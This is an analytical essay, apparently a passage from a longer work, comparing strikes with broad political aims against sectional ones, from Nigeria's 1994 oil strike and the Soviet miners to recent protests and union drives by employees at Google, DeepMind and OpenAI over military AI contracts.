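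Bank staff, teachers and airport workers joined the oil workers' strike, and the Nigerian Labour Congress, a federation of about 40 unions, called a general strike for 3 August. According to Refworld's *Military Government Clampdown on Opposition*, the congress called it off the next day because the government had promised to release Abiola. The government kept him in prison. Workers in the northern states had ignored the call, so the general strike lacked the nationwide support that the election may have had.

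Abacha tried bribes and threats before dismissing the leaders of both oil unions and the congress in mid-August. A federal judge ordered their reinstatement, and The Independent reported that some strikers had begun to return to work but even more stayed away the next day. Abacha responded with decrees, backdated to 18 August, that dissolved the unions' executives and barred the courts from reviewing the decision. The military also seized the unions' offices and bank accounts. The strikers, without money and facing dismissal, gave up on 4 September, according to Amnesty International. PENGASSAN's spokesman said the leaders had suspended the strike "in the interest of the suffering masses" (The Independent).

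NUPENG's general secretary, Frank Kokori, spent almost four years in detention without trial. The authorities freed him in June 1998, after Abacha's sudden death. Abiola died in custody the following month, and Nigeria returned to civilian rule in 1999. Abiola had a claim to office because he had won an election, but the strikers had no way to feed their families or stop the police from arresting their leaders.

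### PENGASSAN's strike of 2025

PENGASSAN did much better with a smaller demand. In August 2025, about 800 engineers and technicians at the Dangote refinery near Lagos, Africa's largest, joined the union, and the company soon dismissed them. IndustriALL's *Strike suspended after conciliation at Dangote Refinery* (2025) says the company was punishing them for joining, while the company alleged sabotage. On 27 September, the union's national executive ordered members across the industry to stop work.

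The union had a deal within three days. According to a letter from the state oil company, reported in Energy Connects' *Nigeria Lost About 16% of Oil Output During 3-Day Dangote Strike*, the strike cut national oil output by about 16 per cent, electricity generation by 20 per cent and marketed gas supply by 30 per cent. The share of oil output lost was slightly smaller than in 1994, when the unions stayed on strike for two months and got nothing.

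The demand was much easier to meet, because Abacha would have had to give up power, whereas Dangote only had to put 800 people back on its payroll. An elected government was also eager to mediate, and the refinery depended directly on the crude oil and gas that PENGASSAN's members had cut off. Even so, the union won less than IndustriALL's report of reinstatement suggests. The agreement quoted in Pluboard's *PENGASSAN suspends strike as Dangote Refinery agrees to recall workers* (2025) sent the workers to other companies in the Dangote group without loss of pay, so the refinery still got rid of the employees who had joined the union.

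This demand mainly served PENGASSAN's own members, although protecting the right to join a union may help other workers. The union did not claim to speak for the nation, so it needed a mandate only from its members. But it imposed power cuts on people it had not consulted, and it defied a court order against the strike. Some of its members have since decided that it does not speak for them. In December 2026, THISDAY's *Aggrieved Members Split from PENGASSAN, Launch NOGESSA, Promise Equal Representation* (2026) reported that a group had left to form a rival union.

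### Who had voted for it?

One test of a political strike is whether an accountable procedure outside the group, such as a public vote, had endorsed the demand.

| Strike | Nearest earlier public vote | How well it supported the demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | British general election, February 1974 | Fairly well: 51 per cent backed opponents of Sunningdale, but an elected Assembly supported it | The Executive fell, but there were no new elections |
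| Venezuela, 2002–03 | Presidential election, 2000 | Badly: Chávez had won | Chávez stayed in office |
| Nigeria, 1994 | Presidential election, 1993 | Well: Abiola had apparently won | Abacha stayed in power |

The test does little to predict who will win. Nigeria's strikers had the best claim and lost, because Abacha could imprison their leaders. The UWC had a weaker claim but won, because it had armed men at the roadblocks and the British government was unwilling to fight them. A mandate may bring a strike more supporters, but they help only if the government needs their cooperation or hesitates to use force against them.

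Passing the test does not prove that a strike serves the public interest either. Northern Ireland's voters had a genuine chance to express their opinion, and most backed candidates who opposed an arrangement that protected the minority. Voting for an aim also does not mean accepting every way of pursuing it. People who voted against Sunningdale in February had not agreed to lose electricity in May, and Nigerians who voted for Abiola had not agreed to go without cooking fuel. The test is mainly a check on committed people, who easily make the mistake of assuming that the public agrees with them.

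One objection is that a dictatorship may leave no such procedure. Abacha had disbanded the legislatures and banned political activity, and Iran's oil workers in 1978 could not realistically have asked for a referendum on the Shah. Under a strict rule, strikes would be unjustified in the countries that need them most, and rulers would benefit from abolishing elections. Nigeria's strikers could meet the test only because the generals had let people vote before annulling the result.

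The objection is right, but it supports some demands more than others. Strikers who cannot consult the public can ask for a free election or the release of political prisoners. Voters can then correct them if they have misjudged public opinion. Demanding a particular ruler gives voters no such chance, unless they have already chosen him, as in Nigeria. Removing a ruler without an agreement on a vote is riskier, as Iranians found in 1979.

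The exception for dictatorships can also be abused, because strikers must decide for themselves whether they live under one. Many of PDVSA's managers believed that Chávez was becoming a dictator. In 2002, however, his opponents could still campaign, publish newspapers and organise a recall vote, none of which was safe in Abacha's Nigeria.

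## What separates the broad strikes from the narrow ones

PENGASSAN, the union of senior staff in Nigeria's oil industry, struck in 1994 to put an elected president in office and in 2025 to get 800 refinery workers their jobs back. Its members held a strategic position both times, so their position cannot explain why their demands differed so much. The table compares ten of the cases described so far on six conditions that might explain the difference. Some entries are rough judgements, especially those about a group's ties to outsiders.

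| Case | Demand | Ordinary political channels closed | State as employer | Wider movement already active | Ties to other workers and neighbours | Internal democracy and leadership | Separate settlement offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's oil workers, 1978 | Sectional, then broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grew during the strikes | Elected committees, many left-wing organisers | Yes: Abadan refused it in October, but most strikers went back in November |
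| Gdańsk shipyard, 1980 | Sectional, then broad | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong with transport workers | Elected delegates, opposition activists | Yes: accepted, then overturned |
| American controllers, 1981 | Mainly sectional | No | Yes | No | Weak | Members' votes, leaders focused on the job | A pay offer, but no allies to abandon |
| Sydney builders' labourers, 1971–75 | Broad | Partly | Mostly no | Yes | Strong with residents, weak with other unions | Strong, with communist leaders | No |
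| San Francisco dockworkers, 1984 | Broad | Only for black South Africans | No | Yes | Strong | Strong, with left-wing activists | No |
| East-coast dockworkers, 2024 | Sectional | No | No | No | Weak | Members voted on the contract | A pay deal, but no allies to abandon |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Broad, for one community | No, but opponents had no seat at the talks | Partly | Yes | Strong among Protestants | Weak, with a self-appointed committee | No |
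| Venezuela's oil staff, 2002–03 | Broad | No, but a court blocked an early referendum | Yes | Yes | Strong with business and the opposition | Senior managers led | An offer of rehiring, refused |
| Nigeria's oil workers, 1994 | Broad | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong in the south, weak in the north | Union officials led | Bribes and threats |
| PENGASSAN, 2025 | Sectional | No | No | No | Weak | National executive ordered the strike | A deal within three days, but no allies to abandon |

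### Movements and neighbours

A wider movement was active in all seven cases with broad demands, if the strikes that spread across Poland in July 1980 are counted as one, and in none of the three with sectional demands. No other condition separates the two groups as well. But a movement alone is not enough to produce broad demands. Iranians had been marching against the Shah since January 1978, and that July the oil workers were still asking for help with their rent.

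The effects of a movement and of ties to other people are hard to separate, because strikers mostly met the movement through people they knew or worked near. Gdańsk comes closest to separating them, because the shipyard's delegates dismissed the other workplaces one afternoon and some of the workforce stayed on strike for them that evening. Poland's political system and the yard's employer had not changed in between, but people from those workplaces had come in and accused the shipyard of abandoning them. This is good evidence that personal contact matters, though it persuaded only a small minority that night.

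Tunisia's revolution of 2010–11 followed a similar course. *Process of Revolutionary Protest Development and Democracy in the Tunisian Revolution* argues that revolutionary protests often do not start out revolutionary, and that they take on new demands as new groups join. On this view, the demands may change because different people are making them, so it is a mistake to look for whatever made the first strikers political.

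Closed political channels only partly explain why some groups strike for broad demands. All three groups that lived under a dictatorship ended up with broad demands, but two of them started with narrow ones, and workers at dozens of Polish workplaces accepted a pay rise in July 1980 and went back to work. Four other groups made broad demands in countries with competitive elections, though three of them could complain that officials had shut them out of a particular decision, such as the Sunningdale talks or the redevelopment of a Sydney suburb.

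In these cases, working for the state did not make strikers political. American controllers worked for the government, faced the president himself as their opponent, and asked for $10,000 each. Sydney's labourers and San Francisco's dockworkers mostly had private employers. State employment probably matters more once a dispute has begun, as in Abadan, where the employer could call in soldiers.

Internal democracy does not explain the difference well either. American controllers had a real say over both the offer and the strike, yet their demands stayed narrow. The Ulster Workers' Council consulted hardly anyone, yet its strike had wider political aims. In Gdańsk, an elected committee accepted the separate settlement, while a partly hand-picked leadership held out for everyone. Members vote for what they want, which may be a shorter working week. Democracy can help a minority with wider aims,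 such as San Francisco's anti-apartheid activists, but they still have to persuade other members at a meeting.

Leaders with political aims are a better predictor, since all seven groups with broad demands had such leaders. Ahlquist and Levi's theory, in which leaders who win good contracts can ask members to support the leaders' causes, may explain the dockworkers. It cannot explain Iran, where the organisers had won nothing yet. Political leaders also did not always lead to broad demands. The same activists were present in Abadan and Gdańsk when their colleagues wanted only money. The west-coast dockworkers' union had the same traditions and president for decades, yet in 1960 it bargained over machines mainly for its existing members.

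An offer of a separate settlement tests whether strikers will hold out for others more than it changes what they want. Most of the Gdańsk workforce accepted such an offer at first, as did most of Iran's southern oil workers, though soldiers helped force the oil workers back to work. Those who refused often doubted that the government would keep its word, which gave them a selfish reason to stay out with the others.

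### Few cases, and famous ones

Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. A table like this one can show that a condition is not necessary or not sufficient, but not how much each condition contributes, because several usually occur together.

The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Historians seldom write about strikes that are only ever about pay, so the famous cases exaggerate how often workers in strategic positions take up other people's causes. If the Gdańsk strike had ended when Lech Wałęsa announced that it was over, few people outside Poland would have heard of it.

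Datasets that include obscure protests avoid some of this. *We want bread and work* uses a collection of labour protests in Bulgaria and finds that workers' claims shifted over time from economic demands towards wider rights, while a more varied set of groups took part alongside unions. Demands can therefore broaden outside revolutions too, although most of these protesters could not have stopped much of the economy.

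The record of what strikers wanted is also unreliable. Winners have more opportunity to write it, as the Islamic Republic did in its official histories of the oil strikes. A written list of demands is better evidence than a memoir, but a committee usually writes it, and committee members tend to be more political than the people they represent. The list also doesn't show which demands the strikers would have traded away.

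### The Soviet miners, 1989–91

The Soviet coal strikes are a useful check on the six conditions, which were not based on them. In July 1989, miners in Mezhdurechensk, a town in the Kuzbass coalfield of western Siberia, stopped work. They wanted soap for washing after their shifts, more food in the shops and better pay. Within about two weeks, several hundred thousand miners had struck, from the Donbas in Ukraine to Vorkuta in the Arctic. Most strike committees avoided politics at first.

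Mikhail Gorbachev's government promised the miners much of what they had asked for, and they went back to work, but it then failed to keep many of those promises. In July 1990, miners held a one-day strike to demand that the government resign. In March 1991, they began a strike of about two months whose demands included Gorbachev's resignation. That strike ended after his rival Boris Yeltsin arranged for the Russian republic to take over the mines on its territory.

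Closed political channels don't explain this case well. The Soviet Union held its first contested national elections in decades in March 1989 and grew freer over the next two years, just as the miners became more political. The growth of a democratic movement and the broken settlement both fit the timing much better. It also mattered that the state was the employer. The government set the price of coal and planned the supply of soap, so miners could reasonably blame Moscow when soap ran short.

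The demand for Gorbachev's resignation was broad, but many miners also expected to gain from it, since they thought their mines would do well if they could sell coal freely. They were mostly wrong. In the 1990s the new Russian government closed many mines, and miners often waited months for their wages. By 1998 they were blocking railway lines and calling for Yeltsin to resign.

Steelworkers in the same towns mostly stayed at work throughout. They had the same government, state employer and empty shops as the miners, and many were the miners' neighbours, so none of these can explain why only the miners struck. Stephen Crowley, an American political scientist, compared the two groups in *Hot Coal, Cold Steel* (1997) and attributed the difference to what their workplaces gave them. Soviet enterprises handed out flats, nursery places, holidays and scarce consumer goods as well as wages. Steel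 plants had more to hand out than mines, partly because they could barter their steel. A steelworker who annoyed his managers therefore had more to lose than a miner did, and could lose his place in the queue for a flat. Managers also needed the workers, because labour was scarce, so Crowley called the relationship mutual dependence.

The comparison is strong because the two sides have so much in common, but any two industries differ in more than one way. Miners work underground in small teams and rely on each other for their lives, which may make it easier for them to organise. Steelworkers may be slower to walk out because a blast furnace can be seriously damaged if it cools. Iran's oil workers are a difficult case for Crowley, since many lived in company houses and struck anyway. But the company did not start evicting them until the strike was well under way, and most of them soon returned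 to work.

### Dependence and privilege

In *Contingent Democrats*, Eva Bellin (2000) similarly argued that organised labour in countries that industrialised late supports democracy when it expects to gain from it. This depends partly on how far unions rely on the state for money, legal privileges and benefits they could not win for themselves. It also depends on how much better off union members are than the rest of the population, which she called aristocratic position. A union that relies heavily on the state and has much better-off members has good reasons to keep a dictator in power, because a government answerable to all the poor might redistribute what the union's members now get.

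Her main example of a union that did so is the CTM, Mexico's largest union confederation. For decades it delivered votes and industrial peace to the ruling party. In return, its members got subsidised housing, credit and steady jobs in a country where a large share of people worked without contracts or social security. The CTM was less democratic than the regime it supported, denouncing the government's decision to legalise left-wing parties in 1977 and protesting against the opposition's electoral gains in 1988.

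South Korean unions had nothing comparable to protect. In the 1970s only a tenth of workers in manufacturing and mining earned enough to reach the government's minimum living standard. The official working week in manufacturing was 54 hours, and successive governments arrested or beat organisers. But fast growth made workers scarce and heavy industry brought thousands of them together on large sites, which gave them bargaining power without the state's help. Workers joined students and church activists in the campaign for democracy in the 1980s.

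Bellin added Zambia, where the economy was collapsing, to check that prosperity was not the real cause. Wages for low- and middle-income workers there fell by an average of 55 per cent in the 1980s. The government repressed the unions, which were based in the copper mines, and they became leading supporters of multiparty elections. In Egypt, union leaders had opposed a multiparty system in the 1970s. They became more favourable towards democracy once the government began to threaten their members' job security, but they still depended on the state and their support remained limited.

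Bellin acknowledged weaknesses in her study. She chose countries because their unions behaved differently, which can bias the result, and she tested four explanations, two for unions and two for business owners, on only ten cases. An anonymous reader suggested that unions with more internal democracy might simply be more supportive of democracy in general. Bellin doubted this, because some democratically minded Mexican unions had made deals with the regime when they were weak, but she left the question open. The controllers and the Gdańsk committee are further reason to doubt the reader's suggestion.

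Iran and Poland fit her theory in an unexpected way, because their official unions relied on the state and did not lead the political strikes. The strikers elected new committees outside them. Dependence may therefore explain what a union's leaders do better than what its members will do without them. Her second condition fits less well. Many of Iran's oil workers were better off than most Iranians, and Venezuela's oil staff had some of the best jobs in the country. Neither group had an independent union that relied on state favours, and Bellin had no case of privileged workers who did not depend on the state. Venezuela suggests that such workers may fight a government that threatens their position, which is not quite the same as fighting for democracy.

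### What happens when workers join in

In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded whether industrial workers, the urban middle class, peasants, or a religious or ethnic group dominated each major movement against a regime between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than any other kind, and more likely than in countries with no mass movement. The evidence for the middle classes was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. *Who Revolt?*, a working-paper version with data up to 2012, also found that the relationship was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

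In *Striking it Free?*, Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018) looked at national trade unions in largely peaceful campaigns. Campaigns with union support were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. The size of a campaign helped only with short-term success. The researchers think unions bring leverage, because the state depends partly on their members' work, and resilience, because their local branches can carry on after arrests in the capital.

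In *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (2022), Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite give the clearest idea of how large the effect is. They collected data on 1,426 organisations that took part in campaigns against African governments between 1990 and 2015. They grouped unions with religious and professional organisations, since all three bring people together every week and none exists to win office. They compared the share of these groups in a country's protests with the country's score two years later on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, allowing for income, growth, oil, elections, earlier levels of democracy and the number of protests.

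A movement in which these groups made up half the organisations led to a slightly higher score, by about 0.054, than a movement without them. For comparison, Eswatini, where unions led a long and unsuccessful campaign for democracy, scored 0.143 in 2015. The effect was larger for older organisations and smaller for those with ties to a political party or the state. Each kind of tie lowered the expected score by 0.016. This different kind of evidence gives some support to Bellin's emphasis on dependence.

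Pinckney and colleagues also qualify the finding about industrial workers. Once they accounted for unions and similar bodies, the share of organisations that drew on workers made little difference by itself. In the more autocratic countries, workers who mobilised through political parties did less for democracy than those who mobilised through unions. A party can be a poor ally, as it was in Zambia. Unions there helped bring a party to power in 1991 under Frederick Chiluba, their former general secretary, but his government soon turned against them.

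All three results could partly reflect good timing, because unions that join a campaign when the government already looks likely to fall will appear to have brought about democracy. Pinckney and colleagues reply that unions would then have to predict the future better than political parties, which seems unlikely. But unions would only have to be more cautious than parties, and a union with offices, savings and legal rights to lose has good reason to let others go first.

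Tunisia may be an example of a union turning to broader causes. In 2000 Bellin described the national union, the UGTT, as a dependent organisation that refused even to print the human rights league's reports in its newspaper. In 2011 it joined the protests that brought down the dictator, and in 2013 it called general strikes when political murders threatened the new democracy. Its local leaders could mobilise people through their own workplace contacts. Egypt's state-run federation, by contrast, stayed out of that country's revolution.

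These studies also start from movements against a regime, so we can learn little from them about why workers join one. Many more unions may have been bargaining over overtime instead. Meardi (2018) notes that Poland, South Africa and South Korea get most of the scholarly attention, while labour's contribution to many other transitions was ambiguous or hard to see.

### When an elected government does the damage

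Recent evidence from democracies is much less encouraging. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy*," examined eleven countries where elected governments have weakened courts, elections or civil liberties since 2000, including Hungary, India, Turkey and the United States. For each country and year, typically about ten country experts had listed the groups that actively supported or opposed the government. There was no country where most of them named unions as important opponents. In Poland and Mexico, most named unions as supporters. Solidarity, which began with the strike in Gdańsk, became a key backer of Law and Justice, the party that Ahlquist and Ntounias hold responsible for weakening Polish democracy.

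Expert lists are imprecise. The category also covered urban workers who belong to no union, and the experts' answers shifted when the party in power changed. But other evidence in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Across 34 European countries, anti-establishment parties did about as well where unions were strong as where they were weak. Among Americans without a degree who voted for a major party in 2024, 55 per cent of union members and 54 per cent of non-members chose Donald Trump.

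Ahlquist and Ntounias explain this much as Bellin would. Unions have lost members and can disrupt less, so they rely more on legal rights, such as automatic collection of dues or a role in setting wages for whole industries, which a hostile government could take away. Leaders who want to protect their organisation therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and unions of public employees have the strongest reason. But keeping quiet is not always safe. Germany's main union federation helped to defeat a coup with a general strike in 1920. In 1933 it declared itself neutral and marched in the Nazis' May Day parade, and stormtroopers occupied its offices the next day.

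The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different situations. Workers under a dictator who bans unions and shoots strikers have little to lose and an obvious opponent. But when an elected government replaces some judges, many union members may have voted for that government, and it is never clear when to strike. South Korea's unions called a general strike within hours when the president declared martial law in December 2024. They were independent, strong in key industries and remembered the last dictatorship, but they also had an unmistakable event to react to.

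Even in ordinary democratic politics, strikes over public policy are most common where unions are moderately strong. Lindvall (2013), in *Union Density and Political Strikes*, studied 16 West European countries and found such strikes most likely where about 35 to 40 per cent of employees belonged to a union. Weaker union movements cannot organise them, and governments tend to negotiate with stronger ones before they strike. Counting political strikes therefore understates how much the strongest unions win, both for other people and for themselves.

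### What the law allows strikers to ask for

The risk of being sued also affects what a union demands. American law requires private employers to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side may hold up a contract by insisting on anything else. Workers at a chemical plant can ask the company to stop polluting a river, but they cannot lawfully refuse to sign a contract until it agrees.

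Since 1947, American law has also banned most secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one company to influence someone else. The ban covers many strikes on behalf of outsiders. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the east-coast dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo. An American importer sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even though the union had a political motive and wanted nothing for its members. The dockworkers could legally have stopped the same ships to seek a pay rise once their contract had expired.

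British law also steers unions toward narrow strikes, though by different means. It protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is between workers and their own employer and is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals. Parliament tightened this definition in 1982, and in 1990 it removed nearly all the remaining protection for solidarity strikes. Since 1999 a union with enough support has been able to force an unwilling employer to bargain, but only over pay, hours and holidays, though many employers agree to discuss more.

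These rules make it harder to tell what workers care about. Nurses who are worried about their patients have to describe understaffing as a problem with their own working conditions, and a researcher who reads their list of demands may conclude they wanted an easier job. This could explain some of the apparent difference between strikers in democracies and those under dictatorships. The Gdańsk workers were already defying the law, so they had no legal reason to leave anything off their list.

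It is less certain how much the law prevents strikes. Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, argues that the effect of legal restrictions has always depended on wider economic and political conditions. A century ago, American unions struck on a large scale despite massive legal repression. On this account, legal restrictions alone cannot explain the shortage of strikes in recent decades. Iran's oil workers and the Soviet miners also struck without waiting for permission.

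The law can make a broad demand cost more than a narrow one, especially when the union has assets. A court can freeze a union's strike fund or bankrupt it with fines, but it has less leverage over an improvised committee of refinery workers with no bank account. The threat of fines helped to end the San Francisco dockworkers' boycott of South African cargo in 1984.

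## What AI workers have used their position for so far

The researchers and engineers who build AI have mostly pressed their demands by signing letters, resigning or threatening to resign, and have rarely stopped work. Their best-known campaigns have been about weapons, surveillance and who runs their companies. The people who make the chips, check the AI's answers or guard the offices have mostly asked for better pay.

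### Two early victories

In 2018, Google employees found out that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them, or one in twenty, signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

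The demand was broad, since the employees stood to gain little from it except a clear conscience. But the victory did not stop the project, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. Conceding was also fairly cheap for Google. Executives had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails suggested they hoped for far more later. In February 2025, Google quietly removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website.

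In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

OpenAI employees' 2023 demand for Sam Altman's return is hard to classify as sectional or broad. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and they wrote that the board had endangered the company's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. His dismissal also put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have made many of them rich. One person could easily have acted out of loyalty, concern for the mission and financial interest.

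The OpenAI staff's threat to quit over Sam Altman's firing in 2023 is still the clearest case of AI researchers using leverage. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by leaving, and the board could not have replaced nearly the entire staff. But they used their leverage against directors whose formal duty was to humanity, ahead of investors or employees. If the directors were right about Altman, the staff defeated a safeguard meant to protect the public.

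### Protests over Israel

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against it at offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids the companies to shut down the services or deny them to particular government bodies. Google therefore could not have met the protesters' demands without breaking the contract.

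In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The company credited the newspaper's reporting, which probably mattered more than the protests, though the protests had kept the subject in the news.

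### Letters about the Pentagon

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of both companies published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to put aside their rivalry and refuse the same two uses.

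The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signatories giving their names. The total later reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

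Other employees pressured their companies separately. More than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Worker groups asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that employees of Google and OpenAI had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had resigned over the controversy.

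These people were helping a competitor, so it is hard to see what they stood to gain. They failed to stop the contracts. The letter may have influenced what executives said in public, since Altman said within a day or so that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted its own cleared researchers to track how the military used its models, and to keep the models in the cloud, away from weapons. But Altman may already have held these views.

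*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had signed Pentagon deals similar to the one Google had just agreed. Google's deal allowed the military to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it. The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000, or roughly one in 190 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About ten times that share had signed the Maven letter.

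Google has made organising harder since 2018. One person told Fortune (2026) that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Project Maven. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had also weakened their bargaining power.

Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for Google than in 2018, when it had risked little more than one contract and the chance of others like it. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google's executives could see that the same might happen to Google if they did as their staff asked.

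### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some employees at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decided to form a union. According to a *WIRED* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), the London campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise about weapons. The organisers object particularly to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They want Google to end those contracts, restore the promise, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

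In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a request for recognition, which would entitle the union to bargain for the staff. Only union members voted, and the company pointed out that the whole workforce had not been balloted. Without knowing how many people voted, it is impossible to say how much support the campaign had.

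The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says that Google managers wrote to the union on 19 May, refusing the request for voluntary recognition but agreeing to continue talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

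On 12 November, the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind Google. The *WIRED* report says that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles would be covered. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 for the London office. The gap may reflect different definitions of who is eligible.

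As of 1 December, the staff had not voted. The union would win with a majority of the votes cast, but organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the staff would vote. A high turnout would give them a much better claim to speak for their colleagues than the May vote did.

Even a convincing victory might not entitle the staff to bargain over what they care about most. In May, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain collectively on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). Employees told Steinhorn that managers now argue a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies staff should work on. The British rules on compulsory recognition largely support management's position, so the staff could win a legal right to bargain over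 holidays without gaining any say over the Pentagon contract, unless Google chose to discuss it.

The right to refuse projects would help individual employees who don't want to work on weapons. It would affect the weapons themselves only if enough people used it and Google could not easily find others to do the work. Steinhorn's sources think DeepMind's researchers would be hard to replace, and say the company is so worried about losing them that it has not laid anyone off for years. This conflicts somewhat with Nolan's sources, who said workers' leverage was eroding, but they were talking about Google and the technology industry more generally.

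The staff have not yet gone on strike. In May, the CWU said that the campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini but presumably carry on with other research. In December, a former employee who had helped with the union drive said that staff were still not close to striking. One researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had come from drawing attention to a project and causing Google enough trouble that it gave the project up.

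Another union, Prospect, is recruiting Google's British staff with more ordinary aims. On 2 November, shortly after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces, it announced an agreement that lets it meet employees in Google's offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The union is recruiting from more than 7,000 people, several times as many as the DeepMind campaign would cover.

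### An engineer and a gag clause

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had been using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, took part in the union drive before she resigned. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", under a rule against aggressive language.

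The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, Liguori stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a "personal sick-out". Liguori formally resigned on 20 October. Her absence put little direct pressure on Google because the military did not depend on her work on power grids.

Liguori had more effect by speaking publicly. DeepMind's contracts banned staff from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives, but she criticised the company anyway. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". In early November, a Google executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving.

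Google also agreed to ease the terms for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Researchers were still asking it to change the older contracts. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024, when it released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements after journalists wrote about the agreements.

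Google did not end either of the contracts that Liguori had resigned over. The gag clause was much easier to give up, since it earned the company no money and suing her would have drawn more attention to what she had said. Dropping it may still matter to the public, because other researchers can now warn about dangerous or unethical work with less fear of a lawsuit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

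That same autumn, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that the researchers disputed this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

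Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The public evidence does not settle whether that happened here. The case may affect future collective protests, although it was not one itself. Colleagues who believe the three researchers will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders, whatever OpenAI intended.

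### Chip bonuses, salaries and guards

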